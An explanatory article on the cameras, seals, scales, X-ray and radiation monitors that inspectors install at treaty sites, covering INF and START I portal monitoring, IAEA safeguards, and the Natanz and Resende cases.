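# Monitoring equipment installed by inspectors at treaty-verified sites, and how host states accept or contest it

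## Installed monitoring equipment and the decisions a treaty must make about it

Some arms control agreements allow inspectors to install cameras, seals, scales, radiation detectors and, in rare cases, X-ray machines on another country's territory. The equipment may stay for years, recording what happens at a missile factory or a nuclear plant when no inspector is present. Some states have accepted such equipment, others have refused it, and a few have accepted it and later removed it.

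An early case began on 2 July 1988, when Colonel Douglas Englund of the US Army led 24 American inspectors to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city with a large missile plant. The same day, Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived with 21 Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, where an American plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile. According to the historical account *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, both teams had the right to monitor the factory gates around the clock for up to 13 years and to patrol the perimeter, but not to enter the plant. The American compound at Votkinsk eventually included a data collection centre and a shelter where railcars leaving the factory waited until a cable pulled them through an imaging system. The Soviet Union still assembled a permitted missile at the plant, the SS-25. Its first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, so the Americans needed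 to know which missile was in the canister.

### What counts as installed equipment

Both teams worked under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Its inspection protocol, reproduced in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), forbids the "inspected Party" from interfering with "the installed equipment". Installed equipment means instruments that stay at a monitored site between inspectors' visits, or without any visits. The host state, which most treaty texts call the "inspected Party", is the state where the site is located. The inspecting side is the state or international body that runs the inspection and reads the data.

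Diplomats class satellites among "national technical means". *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, defines these as technologies that a state owns and operates itself to monitor another's obligations. Unlike installed equipment, a satellite needs no permission from the country below, and the INF Treaty also forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites. But a satellite cannot see inside a closed canister, and it is poorly suited to finding underground facilities or small-scale work within a large complex of buildings.

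The host state declares how many missiles or how much nuclear material it has, and where. Inspectors often install equipment to check these declarations. At Votkinsk, the Soviet side had to declare any shipment big and heavy enough to hold a banned missile before it reached the gate, and the Americans then checked the declaration with scales and sensors.

Installed equipment is most similar to the portable equipment that visiting inspectors carry. At other sites, the INF protocol allowed short visits, normally of no more than 24 hours, with portable scales, radiation detectors and devices for measuring length. The host's escorts examined this equipment when the team entered the country, and the team took it with them when they left. A host can stop sensitive work for a day during such a visit, but it cannot do so for a camera that runs all year.

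A few objects test the boundary:

- A seal may have no power supply and may record nothing except that someone has opened it. It still counts, because it stays in place and does its work while the inspectors are away. Installed equipment is therefore a wider notion than "continuous on-site monitoring", the handbook's term for permanent observation by devices, resident staff or both. UNIDIR and VERTIC in fact present seals as a way to avoid continuous monitoring, since a periodic check that they are intact is enough.
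- The imaging system at Votkinsk needed people to operate it. It counts too, since it remained at the gate from one railcar to the next.
- A camera that belongs to the host, but whose pictures the inspectors also use, qualifies as well. Ownership is a separate question.
- Spare parts in a storeroom at the site do not qualify until someone puts them to use, although a suspicious host has reason to care what is in the crate.
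- The seismic stations that listen for nuclear tests fall outside the definition. They stand permanently on a host's soil, but they detect explosions far away and do not monitor the place where they stand.

### Why inspectors want it and what it costs the host

One reason to leave monitoring equipment at sites is that there are too few inspectors to watch them all continuously. By its own count, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a core of about 275 regularly deployed inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. Staffing one post day and night takes more than four people working forty-hour weeks, so all 275 inspectors could cover only about 65 posts, with nobody left for other work.

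Instruments also keep working where people cannot go. War has disrupted inspectors' access to nuclear sites in Ukraine, and the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) credits remote data collection, unattended monitors and surveillance systems with preserving "continuity of knowledge" there, meaning an unbroken record that lets inspectors establish what happened to an item while they were away. The agency puts the availability of its surveillance systems, unattended monitors and electronic seals above 99.9 per cent for the year to June 2025. That figure measures how rarely the systems failed in use and does not show whether cameras were pointed at the right things.

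Monitoring equipment can save inspectors' time, but the savings are easy to overstate. Instruments that transmit their data to headquarters spare inspectors the trip to collect it, and the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010. These savings matter to the agency, whose head of safeguards, Massimo Aparo, describes its operating environment as more financially strained than ever in World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*. But the IAEA also lists some 55,600 items of safeguards equipment, in the field and at headquarters, which cost it more than €259 million, and it expects that from the late 2020s replacement needs will exceed past contributions. At Votkinsk the equipment did not replace people at all, since the treaty allowed up to 30 resident inspectors alongside it. Savings are greatest for devices that work unattended,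 such as seals and cameras.

UNIDIR and VERTIC also point out that a device can be limited to information relevant to the treaty, whereas an inspector who walks through a plant may notice much else. They see this as an advantage of inspectors too, since a person can discover something nobody had briefed them to expect, and a host planning to cheat cannot be sure what a visitor will spot. A fixed instrument is more predictable, which should appeal to an honest host with secrets to protect but is a weakness for the inspecting side.

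The device is foreign, its designers may work for an adversary, and it stays on the host's ground at all hours, including when the host is doing things unrelated to the treaty. The inspecting side, in turn, worries that the host, which has custody of the device, might tamper with it or turn it off. Both sides therefore need to check the device, the host through certification that it is safe and reveals nothing beyond what was agreed, and the inspecting side through authentication that it is genuine and its reports are true.

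### Five decisions

Negotiators who want installed equipment have to settle five matters. The INF Treaty gave one set of answers, and other regimes have answered differently.

1. Where does the device go? The INF instruments stood at the factory's exits, outside the perimeter, and none went onto the production floor. Nuclear inspectors place cameras and seals inside the plant. Proximity to the work usually buys better evidence and exposes more of the host's business.

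2. Does the other side accept the same? UNIDIR and VERTIC describe a usual rule of reciprocity in arms control: each party would like to look deeply into the other's affairs, and can expect to do so only if it accepts equal intrusion. The United States opened Magna for this reason, although the plant no longer made the banned missile's motors.

3. What may the device record? A scale yields a weight and a camera yields a picture, which may hold far more than the treaty requires. Limits can be built into the machine, as with the X-ray equipment at Votkinsk, whose resolution was set too low to reveal sensitive design details.

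4. Who supplies it? Under the INF protocol the inspecting side installed its own instruments, while the host provided electricity, water, concrete and lumber at the inspectors' expense. Elsewhere the host provides some of the cameras.

5. Who holds the data? The INF inspectors ran their own data centre beside the plant, with telephone lines to their embassy, and gave the host a written report every month. Other systems send data to a headquarters abroad, or store it in the device until an inspector comes to fetch it.

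The answers depend on one another. A host that has a firm limit on what a camera records may allow it closer to the production line. A host that supplies the camera itself may worry less about hidden functions, but the inspecting side may then trust the camera less. Negotiators can trade concessions on one point for concessions on another, so whether any single answer is generous or harsh depends on the other four.

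### Three moments of consent

A host state consents to monitoring equipment first when it signs and ratifies the treaty, and again when it approves a particular installation, such as a camera of a specific model, location and field of view. After that, it must tolerate the device's daily operation by leaving the power on and the lens uncovered, and by letting technicians in to make repairs.

These moments can be far apart. The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, named the plants, listed the types of sensor, and required each host to ensure that the other side could set up a permanent monitoring system within six months of entry into force. But it left the characteristics of the inspection equipment and the methods for using it to a joint body, the Special Verification Commission. According to the US State Department, the two sides did not sign their agreed statement on inspection procedures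 at Votkinsk until December 1988, a year after signing the treaty and five months after the first inspectors had arrived.

Suppose a state signs a treaty allowing its rival to install cameras "at agreed points" in its rocket-engine plants. The rival proposes a camera above the loading dock of one plant. The host's security service objects that the camera would also film a hall where engineers build an unrelated satellite, and offers a spot by the car park instead, where the dock is out of view. The rival declines. Two years later there is still no camera, but the host has arguably not broken the treaty, because it promised to allow cameras only at agreed points and the two sides have not agreed on any. An outsider would struggle to tell whether the host is protecting a real secret or using the satellite as a pretext.

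Drafters can narrow this gap by writing the place, the device and a deadline into the treaty, but each detail is one more thing to dispute before signature. UNIDIR and VERTIC observe that postponing details can make a treaty easier to agree but can then jeopardise its implementation. Slow progress in settling those details later does not always indicate bad faith. Canada has been working with the IAEA to improve monitoring at its reactors and fuel stores. In the year to June 2025, the agency finished installing cameras at one site, while talks continued about equipment at other facilities and who would pay for it.

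Daily toleration is the most fragile of the three, since a host can withdraw it at any time without renouncing anything. The INF protocol tried to secure it by banning interference and giving the inspecting side the right to repair and replace its systems. But a legal duty does not guarantee that a host will comply. The IAEA (2026) reported that Iran, though still bound by its safeguards agreement, told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and continuing threats had made normal implementation legally untenable.

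### The regimes and how they bind the host

How much each moment of consent counts depends on how the host came under inspection in the first place. Three of the main regimes are bilateral treaties between equals, in the sense that both parties hold the same basic rights on paper:

- The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.
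- START I, signed in 1991, reduced the two countries' long-range nuclear forces and continued the monitoring of factory gates. The US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* gives the inspecting side the right to install listed equipment at each monitored facility, television cameras among it, and to keep spare parts there.
- New START, the American–Russian successor of 2010, relied on data exchanges and visiting inspectors and had no permanent monitoring at factory gates.

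Two other regimes are multilateral, and an international organisation carries out the inspections. IAEA safeguards make more use of installed equipment, and 191 states had agreements in force with the agency in June 2025. These states' obligations differ because the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards only under voluntary offers. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans an entire class of weapon, and its organisation in The Hague inspects both former weapons sites and ordinary chemical companies. In both regimes, the host usually belongs to the body that inspects it and has a say in how that body is run. No party to a bilateral treaty has such a say over its rival's inspectors.

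The United Nations imposed inspections on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council, whose decisions bind states, ordered Iraq to disarm and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that it did. UNMOVIC later took over from UNSCOM. Iraq had no right to install equipment in return, and its initial agreement was a condition of the ceasefire. The inspectors still had to get each camera mounted and keep it running inside plants that Iraqis managed and guarded.

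## Placement at the factory gate in the missile treaties

The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* kept inspectors and their instruments outside the plant. In exchange, the host had to send everything large enough to hold a banned missile out through a single gate, the portal, where the inspecting side could examine it. Section IX of the treaty's Inspection Protocol sets out the terms.

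### The rule in Section IX

The host maintains an agreed perimeter around the site and designates a portal with at most one rail line and one road, no more than 50 metres apart. Any vehicle that could contain an intermediate-range ballistic missile, or its longest stage, must leave through this portal. A stage is one of the rocket sections that burn in turn and then drop off. The site may have two other exits for smaller traffic, which sensors also monitor. Aircraft may not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency, and the host must notify the inspectors beforehand.

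The inspecting side may construct up to three buildings outside the perimeter for its data centre and headquarters, with a combined floor space of 150 square metres, plus a storehouse of up to 500 square metres. It may install scales, vehicle sensors, cameras and devices for measuring vehicles at any of the exits. The treaty allows instruments that measure a missile stage inside its canister, and imaging equipment that shows what the canister contains, only at the portal.

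Besides supplying power and building materials, the host must dig, pour concrete foundations and cut trenches for cables between the instruments if the inspecting side asks and pays for this groundwork. The host may not interfere with the equipment or restrict the inspectors' access to it. The inspectors, in turn, may not cut the host off from its existing buildings and security systems at the gate, or alter those buildings without its consent.

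The two governments settled many of the remaining details in the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in Geneva on 21 December 1989, eighteen months after the treaty entered into force. By then the portal at Votkinsk had one rail line and one road, and the Soviet side had closed the site's only other exit. The Memorandum listed the instruments the Americans would install if that exit reopened. Magna had two exits besides its portal, which had one road.

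Monitoring the gate is of little use if objects can leave through holes in the fence, so the inspectors could also patrol the perimeter after telling the host. The Memorandum limited them to checking that the fence was intact and that nobody had moved, or tried to move, an object over or through it.

### A railcar leaves Votkinsk

Under Section IX, an outgoing vehicle faces further inspection only if it is both large enough and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. The two sides had not yet agreed on scales for railcars, and the Memorandum provided that vehicles leaving Votkinsk would not be weighed. Instead, the host would open every railcar 14.00 metres or longer. Either side could end this arrangement with six months' notice and return to the weight criterion, once both had approved the scales. The arrangement exposed more of the plant's ordinary traffic, because weighing would have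 exempted long but lightly loaded railcars.

Suppose that a railcar carries a permitted SS-25 in its launch canister. Under the Memorandum of Agreement it would pass through the following steps.

1. **Declaration.** At least 30 minutes before the railcar reaches the portal, the Soviet side tells the inspectors when it will arrive and whether it contains a missile at least as large and heavy as an SS-20. For an SS-25, the answer is yes.

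2. **Entry.** The inspectors make sure that the monitoring area is clear, close the other barriers and open the one at the main gate. The railcar rolls through at no more than ten kilometres per hour.

3. **Measurement.** Rows of infrared lights and sensors beside the track measure the railcar as it passes and send the figures to the data centre. A railcar shorter than 14.00 metres would leave at this point.

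4. **Weighing.** The original Protocol allows the inspectors to weigh the railcar here. Under the 1989 arrangement they skip this step.

5. **Opening the railcar.** The Soviet side opens the car, indoors if it prefers. The inspectors look inside and measure the length and diameter of the canister. If the host had declared that there was no missile, they would look for any container or covered object large enough to hold one, and the host would have to show that it did not.

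6. **Imaging.** The Soviet side closes the railcar and moves it to the imaging track, where the inspectors attach it to a transport system that draws it past an X-ray beam at 15 to 18 centimetres per second. Markers that the host has fixed to the outside of the car show them when to turn the beam on and off. The permitted image is about 3.4 metres long, so the beam is on for roughly twenty seconds.

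7. **Opening the canister.** Eight times a year the inspectors may also have the front end of a canister opened, so that they can see the missile and measure its second stage directly. The missile stays in the canister.

8. **Record.** An inspector and a Soviet escort sign two paper copies of the X-ray image, which go into the monthly report, and the railcar leaves.

The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the imaging step caused a dispute in March 1990 that drew in US Secretary of State James Baker.

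Under the Memorandum, if the X-ray machine failed and the inspectors could not repair it within four hours, the railcar could leave without an image. But if the host or events outside anyone's control had caused the fault, the railcar had to wait for the repair. The inspectors could therefore miss an image because their own equipment was unreliable, while a host that sabotaged the machine would have delayed its own deliveries.

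Routine factory traffic required some exceptions to inspection. A railcar that had to leave Votkinsk only to turn around could do so without inspection if two inspectors went with it and nobody unloaded anything on the way. At Magna, trucks carrying nitroglycerin drove through the gate without stopping. The Soviet inspectors could measure each type of truck once, and after that they recognised it from information the Americans had given them.

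### Why the test turned on the second stage

Most of these steps could not distinguish the permitted SS-25 from the banned SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, their canisters were also similar in size and weight, as were the railcars that carried them. Weighing or measuring the canisters from outside would therefore have given much the same result for both. The clearest difference was inside the canister. The SS-20 had two stages, the second 2.87 metres long, while the SS-25 had three, the second 3.07 metres long.

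The treaty's wording also gave inspectors a reason to examine the second stage. Article VI of the INF Treaty let each party build a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a stage of a banned missile, provided the two stages were not interchangeable. The Soviet Union used this allowance for the SS-25's first stage. Any other stage had to look different, so Section IX directed inspectors who looked into a canister to confirm that the missile had no more than one look-alike stage.

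A difference of 20 centimetres is about 7 per cent of the length of the stage. Each pixel of the X-ray image covered 7.2 millimetres, so the difference spanned about 28 pixels, enough to see even in a coarse image. Measurement error made the stages harder to tell apart. Under the Memorandum, measurements of missiles covered by the treaty could differ from the declared figure by up to three per cent. If the same margin had applied to both second stages, an SS-20 stage could have measured up to 2.96 metres and an SS-25 stage as little as 2.98, leaving a gap of about two centimetres.

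The eight canister openings a year addressed the American worry that the Soviet Union might hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister. On their own, they would have been a weak check on a single hidden missile. If the plant shipped 80 canisters a year and the inspectors opened eight at random, they would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a single hidden SS-20. If five were hidden, the chance of finding at least one would be about 42 per cent. The openings were therefore better at deterring sustained cheating than at catching one shipment, and the inspecting side had good reason to want an image of every canister as well.

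Both methods identified a known type of missile by its dimensions, but the treaty banned missiles by range, which no instrument at a gate can measure. A new intermediate-range missile with the same external dimensions as the SS-25 might have passed. The United States would have had to detect it another way, such as by observing its flight tests.

### START I puts the details in the treaty

The two sides wrote much of the gate's layout into annexes to START I rather than leaving it to later talks. The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* also required at least 30 days' notice before a team arrived to survey a site or set up a monitoring system.

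Annex 9, in the U.S. Department of State's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment for the Perimeter and Portal*, has one list of equipment for each inspecting side. The main differences are these:

| Task | Soviet equipment at American plants | American equipment at Soviet plants |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting vehicles | Infrared and magnetic sensors | Wire loops that sense metal, infrared beams, gate-opening sensors |
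| Measuring vehicles | Television cameras, with infrared arrays and a Doppler sensor at road exits | Infrared beams, and cameras with a measuring rod in view |
| Watching the perimeter | Sensor cable attached to the fence | Video cameras and motion detectors |
| Weighing road vehicles | Scales supplied by the host | Scales supplied by the host |
| Confirming that signals are genuine | No device listed | Data authentication devices |
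| Securing unused road exits | No device listed | Seals on the gates |

Each list ends by allowing other equipment that both parties agree on, so gaps in the table could be filled later. The two sides sometimes had different hardware for the same task. To detect someone breaching the fence, the Soviet monitors could run cable along it in segments of up to 500 metres and receive a signal locating any disturbance, while the Americans preferred to watch the fence on a screen.

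Annex 9 also specifies the cameras' positions and heights. The Soviet cameras that measured vehicles stood on masts three or six metres high. Those filming from the side could be no more than 50 metres from the vehicle's route, at right angles to it, and those facing the traffic could be no more than 30 metres from the middle of the screening area. American cameras along the perimeter could be up to 50 metres apart and no more than eight metres above the ground.

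Both sides also had to agree on each camera's field of view, which then stayed fixed, so an inspector in the operations centre could not turn a camera towards a workshop with open doors. This probably protected the host more than the height limit did, since a camera eight metres up has a view over most fences.

The host supplied the scales, so it had one less foreign device to worry about, but the inspecting side had to rely on its rival's instrument. Monitors could send video snapshots, photographs and other data home over two dedicated telephone lines or by satellite, but only unencrypted, so the host could read whatever they sent. The American authentication devices did not conflict with this rule, because they showed whether anyone had altered a signal on its way from the camera without hiding its contents from the host.

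The order of the checks is in Annex 5, the U.S. Department of State's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*. As at Votkinsk, the host announces a large shipment at least 30 minutes ahead. Any vehicle at a road exit that turns out to be large enough to hold a controlled missile or stage has to go to the portal instead. But START I gave the host more control over what happened next. If the host declared that a large vehicle held no controlled item, its escort decided how to prove this:

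- The monitors could measure the cargo space or its doors, and let the vehicle go if a missile would not fit.
- They could weigh the vehicle with its load, and let it go if it was too light.
- They could look inside from a place that the escort chose, provided that they could see the whole interior from there.

If the first or second method did not settle the matter, the monitors moved on to a more revealing one. Under START I, the host could choose to have the contents of a closed container X-rayed instead of opening it, with six months' notice if no machine was in place. Before START I, the inspecting side had a right to use imaging at Votkinsk.

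The monitors did less with a canister that the host declared to contain a missile. They could read its unique identifier and measure its outside, and then they had to let it go. The treaties' different purposes probably explain this. The INF Treaty banned whole types of missile, so a host that cheated would try to pass off a banned missile as a permitted one. START I limited numbers, so a host had little to gain by declaring a missile that it did not have. It was more likely to hide one in a vehicle declared to be empty, and the longest procedures in Annex 5 cover those vehicles.

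### What a gate can control

The portal is a chokepoint, a place every controlled item has to pass through. A sensor there reveals little about the rest of the plant. The Americans at Votkinsk could see the outsides of trucks, the interiors of long railcars and one section of a missile, but not how workers cast the fuel, what the machine tools looked like or which other projects shared the building. However, the monthly report included the number of railcars and trucks that had left with a declared missile, so the United States received a running count of the plant's shipments of SS-25s, which the INF Treaty did not limit.

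This protection depends on the controlled item being large, because a 14-metre threshold lets nearly all of a factory's traffic pass without a search. Some feature measurable at the gate must also distinguish the item from permitted goods, as the second stage did. The item also has to pass the sensor, which is why Section IX deals at such length with fences, spare exits and aircraft. Even then, gate monitoring detects only what leaves the plant. It would not have revealed a banned missile kept in a storeroom inside, and it does not cover a factory that the host never declared.

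The missile treaties had to deal with several items that met these conditions poorly:

- **A missile without its canister.** The Americans had agreed not to inspect shipments smaller than an SS-20 canister, but an SS-20 without its canister or front section was only 14.00 metres long and would have fitted into a smaller package. In Geneva on 12 May 1988 the Soviet side promised that no shipment of an in-between size would leave the plant. The inspectors could check this promise with a measuring device, because such a shipment would have broken it whatever was inside.

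- **A single stage.** Section IX mentions the longest stage as well as the complete missile, but the threshold adopted for Votkinsk in 1989 corresponded to a nearly complete SS-20. Either stage alone was shorter than 14 metres, so it could have left in a short railcar that nobody opened. To benefit, the Soviet Union would have needed another place to assemble the missiles in secret. The gate made cheating harder here without ruling it out.

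- **A rocket motor.** At plants that made mobile missiles with several independently aimed warheads, START I let monitors check up to five times a year that no first-stage motor was leaving with its nozzle attached. The rule says nothing about a motor without a nozzle. The negotiators had to decide how complete a part must be before it counts, and a host can stop work just short of any such line.

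- **A cruise missile.** The INF Treaty also banned ground-launched cruise missiles. The American model was just over half a metre in diameter and travelled in a canister about seven metres long, which fits in an ordinary truck. It would have slipped under the length threshold at Votkinsk and the diameter threshold at Magna, which was 1.02 metres. The treaty provided for portal monitoring only at plants that made ballistic missiles.

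Lowering the threshold is an obvious remedy, but each reduction brings more innocent traffic into the search. The parties did use a lower threshold at Magna, where the controlled item was a single stage and the host had to open any vehicle that could hold a cargo at least 3.25 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter. If a treaty controlled a guidance unit the size of a suitcase, the inspectors would have to open every van and car boot and search the workers' bags, and within a few months they would know most of what the plant bought, sold and threw away. The host would lose the privacy that made the gate acceptable, and the inspectors would have far more work and more chances to miss something.

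Materials that can be divided into any quantity are even harder to monitor at the gate. A plant can send out uranium, plutonium or a toxic chemical in small amounts over many months, and some of these materials can flow through a pipe, so a size threshold will not catch them. Inspectors have to measure the material where the plant stores or processes it, so they must ask the host to accept instruments inside the building.

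## Placement inside nuclear and chemical plants

Nuclear material can leave a plant a little at a time, so the IAEA establishes how much the plant should hold, measures how much is there, and investigates any difference.

The rules for this audit come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Specialists usually call it by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The host keeps accounts for each part of a plant, and inspectors check them against their own measurements. The quantity that matters most is "material unaccounted for":

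Material unaccounted for = (last physical count + increases − decreases) − new physical count

A plant's material accounts rarely balance exactly, even when no material has been diverted, because instruments have errors and some material sticks to the inside of pipes. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 0.5 per cent. The uncertainty is 40 kilograms, while the IAEA's planning figure for a single bomb is 8 kilograms, so the accounts alone could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for several bombs. INFCIRC/153 therefore supplements accounting with containment, meaning walls, tanks and sealed vessels that hold the material in, and with surveillance of any movement. Both require equipment close to the material.

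### How inspectors choose a location

INFCIRC/153 divides a plant into material balance areas. Inspectors must be able to determine how much nuclear material enters and leaves each area, and how much is inside. Each area contains key measurement points, where the material is in a form they can measure.

The term "strategic point" is broader, covering places for cameras and seals as well as places for taking measurements. The agency chooses these points while studying the plant's design, so that together they provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. Under this definition, inspectors can insist on another camera if the existing points leave a gap, and the host can object to a camera that duplicates what a seal already shows.

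A uranium enrichment plant, for example, raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need around 90 per cent. The plant turns a uranium compound into gas and passes it through groups of centrifuges, called cascades. Operators attach cylinders of feed at one end and collect the enriched product and the depleted "tails" at the other. The obvious strategic points are the stations where they connect and weigh these cylinders.

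Suppose the operator feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium to make a product of 4 per cent, leaving tails of 0.3 per cent. The figures should be close to these:

| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feed | 1,000 | 0.711% | 7.11 |
| Product | 111 | 4.0% | 4.44 |
| Tails | 889 | 0.3% | 2.67 |

The last two rows add up to the first. If someone had removed a kilogram of uranium-235, the sum would be a kilogram short. Inspectors can do this check without looking at the centrifuges, provided no uranium enters or leaves by another route.

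INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to take account of new technology and to follow the flow of material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points". It does not prescribe particular devices, so a rule written in 1972 can cover digital cameras and laser scanners. The same clause appears in Iran's safeguards agreement.

Other clauses protect the host. Safeguards must avoid undue interference with the plant's operation, and inspectors may not delay its work, operate it themselves or give orders to its staff. If they need a valve opened, they have to ask the operator. The agency may require only the information it needs, and a host can keep especially sensitive drawings on its own premises for inspectors to read there.

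The model also limits inspectors' time, which makes installed equipment more valuable. The IAEA allows at most one sixth of an inspector-year of routine inspection for each reactor. That is 50 working days of up to eight hours, or 400 hours, which is less than 5 per cent of the year. The agency must depend on seals, cameras and detectors the rest of the time.

Inspectors focus most on plants with the most sensitive material. According to the IAEA, its analysts estimate how long a state would need to complete each technical route to a weapon, and classify routes of two years or less as "near term". The agency verifies more often and more intensively for short routes and for those that involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that can produce them.

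### From design information to the facility attachment

The process begins when the host submits a description of the plant on a form called the design information questionnaire. For a new plant, it must do so as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. The description covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route material takes through the plant, and the operator's procedures for measuring and counting it.

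The IAEA uses this information to draw the material balance areas and to propose strategic points and a combination of instruments for each. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the description. At a Japanese plant for making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides, the agency has been checking the main process building during construction, while pipes and openings are still easy to see.

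The two sides then negotiate the Subsidiary Arrangements, which specify how the agreement will work in practice. The part that covers an individual plant, called the facility attachment, records the strategic points, accounting procedures and equipment. INFCIRC/153 itself does not use the term "facility attachment".

Under the IAEA model, the agency has a general right to use its own instruments, but inspectors can arrange to install equipment or apply seals only "if so agreed and specified in the Subsidiary Arrangements".

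A host could exploit this by prolonging the talks, but one that values its privacy has a reason to finish the attachment. Both sides must make every effort to bring the arrangements into force within 90 days of the agreement itself, and the agency can begin inspections in the meantime. Until the strategic points are settled, inspectors checking the host's initial report may go wherever that report or their own inspections indicate nuclear material is present. Once the points are settled, routine inspections are confined to them.

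If talks fail, either side can take most disputes to arbitration. The agency's Board of Governors, on which member states sit, can also call on a host to take a step the Board considers essential and urgent, without waiting for the dispute procedure to end. Neither remedy directly gets a device installed, so a host that keeps objecting to one can probably still delay it.

The facility attachment also has to change with the plant. If a new crane will block a camera's view of a storage pond, for example, the operator must tell the agency early enough for the two sides to adjust the arrangements, perhaps by moving the camera or sealing the pond's exit. Such changes cost more when cables have to pass through thick shielding walls, so the agency encourages designers to plan for safeguards before construction. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared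 responsibility* (2026) reports that Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, cited closer work with industry on this as an achievement.

### What the main instruments record

Technicians often mount surveillance cameras above a fuel pond, a loading bay or a hatch. The cameras usually take still pictures at set intervals, which must be shorter than the time someone would need to remove an item. If lifting a heavy cask out of a pond takes twenty minutes, a camera that takes a picture every five minutes should record the lift several times. The pictures can show that the cask moved but not what was inside.

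At that rate, one camera takes about 105,000 pictures a year, nearly all of them showing no activity. The IAEA has authorised deep-learning software to help review images at seven Canadian facilities, and says it substantially reduces inspectors' reviewing time. The cameras have long-lasting batteries and, according to the IAEA, tamper-indicating housings, so inspectors can detect a power cut or an opened case.

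Seals show whether someone has opened a container, a door or a valve. Inspectors had to send an older metal seal to headquarters for examination, but they can check its replacement on site. An electronic seal typically passes light through a loop of optical fibre and records the time of any break. By mid-2025 the IAEA had deployed its newest electronic model at eight facilities in four states. An intact seal on a container shows only that the contents have stayed there since they were last measured, so a mistake in that measurement persists as long as the seal remains intact.

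A laser scanner can replace many individual seals in large stores. The agency's "laser curtain" detects anything that enters a defined space around the stored casks. Five facilities in four states had one by the end of 2024.

Unattended radiation detectors measure gamma rays or neutrons from material as it passes or while it sits in a container. Unlike a camera, they can help distinguish fuel from a dummy. Detectors built for glove boxes at the Japanese mixed-oxide plant will be used to find "partial defects", meaning items from which someone has taken some, but not all, of the material. The United States has given the agency another unattended system, which determines the enrichment of uranium in a cylinder and the mass of uranium-235 it holds.

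A detector beside a pipe may reveal the plant's rate of production but nothing about its layout, while a camera in the same room may reveal the layout and anything else in view, so a host might accept one and object to the other. Inspectors often want both, because instruments of different kinds are less likely to fail for the same reason. The agency recently approved such a dual system of containment and surveillance for a dry fuel store in Brazil.

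The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to an agency video reported by Xinhua. The camera total has barely changed since 2022, when the IAEA counted 1,414 and monitored 159 facilities remotely. An undated IAEA page also lists about 400 radiation and other sensors.

The IAEA reported monitoring equipment in 59 states in June 2025, fewer than a third of those with safeguards agreements. Ninety-nine states had protocols that simplify safeguards where there is little or no nuclear material, and many of these states therefore have nothing that would justify a permanent camera.

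### The enrichment monitor at Natanz

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent for 15 years. Inspectors could check this by sending gas samples to a laboratory in Austria, but results could take weeks. Iran also agreed to let the IAEA use an online enrichment monitor, which the agency began operating at the Natanz enrichment plant in January 2016.

The monitor measures gas as it flows through a pipe from the cascades. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays with a characteristic energy of about 186 kiloelectronvolts, and a detector outside the pipe counts them. The count depends on the enrichment, but also on how much gas is in front of the detector. Other sensors therefore measure the pressure and temperature, from which a computer can work out the density. In simplified form:

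Enrichment = K × (N − B) × T / p

Here N is the number of gamma rays counted per second, and B is the background, including radiation from uranium stuck to the pipe wall. T is the gas's absolute temperature and p is its pressure. K is a constant that technicians determine by calibrating the device for that pipe.

If the operator doubles the pressure, the gas signal doubles, but the calculated enrichment stays the same because the calculation divides by pressure. If the enrichment rises from 3.5 to 20 per cent at constant pressure and temperature, the signal rises almost sixfold. The background is harder to correct for because deposits build up over time and may contain uranium from earlier production at a different enrichment.

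The location suited both sides fairly well. Inspectors could get the information the deal required from the gas in the pipe without learning anything about the rotors inside the centrifuges. But the monitor measured only the gas flowing past it and could not detect a secret plant elsewhere or a cascade connected to a different pipe, so inspectors still needed seals, cameras and visits. Iran removed the monitor in 2022, along with other equipment installed under the deal.

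### The screened centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's state nuclear fuel company was preparing to open an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges that the navy had developed. By early 2004 panels hid the centrifuges, and the government refused to let IAEA inspectors look behind them. Officials said the machines contained valuable national technology, and that even their outward appearance could help a competitor.

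The refusal caused alarm partly because the IAEA was then investigating Iran's centrifuges, and diplomats feared that Iran would demand the same treatment. Some outside analysts suspected that Brazil was hiding a design of foreign origin. The panels were not evidence of this, since a state protecting a real industrial secret would have put up the same ones.

The inspectors could still weigh the cylinders of feed, product and tails, sample the gas, and use seals and cameras around the cylinder stations. They could also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which might reveal uranium enriched beyond the declared level. Both the IAEA and the agency that Brazil and Argentina had created to inspect each other applied safeguards in Brazil.

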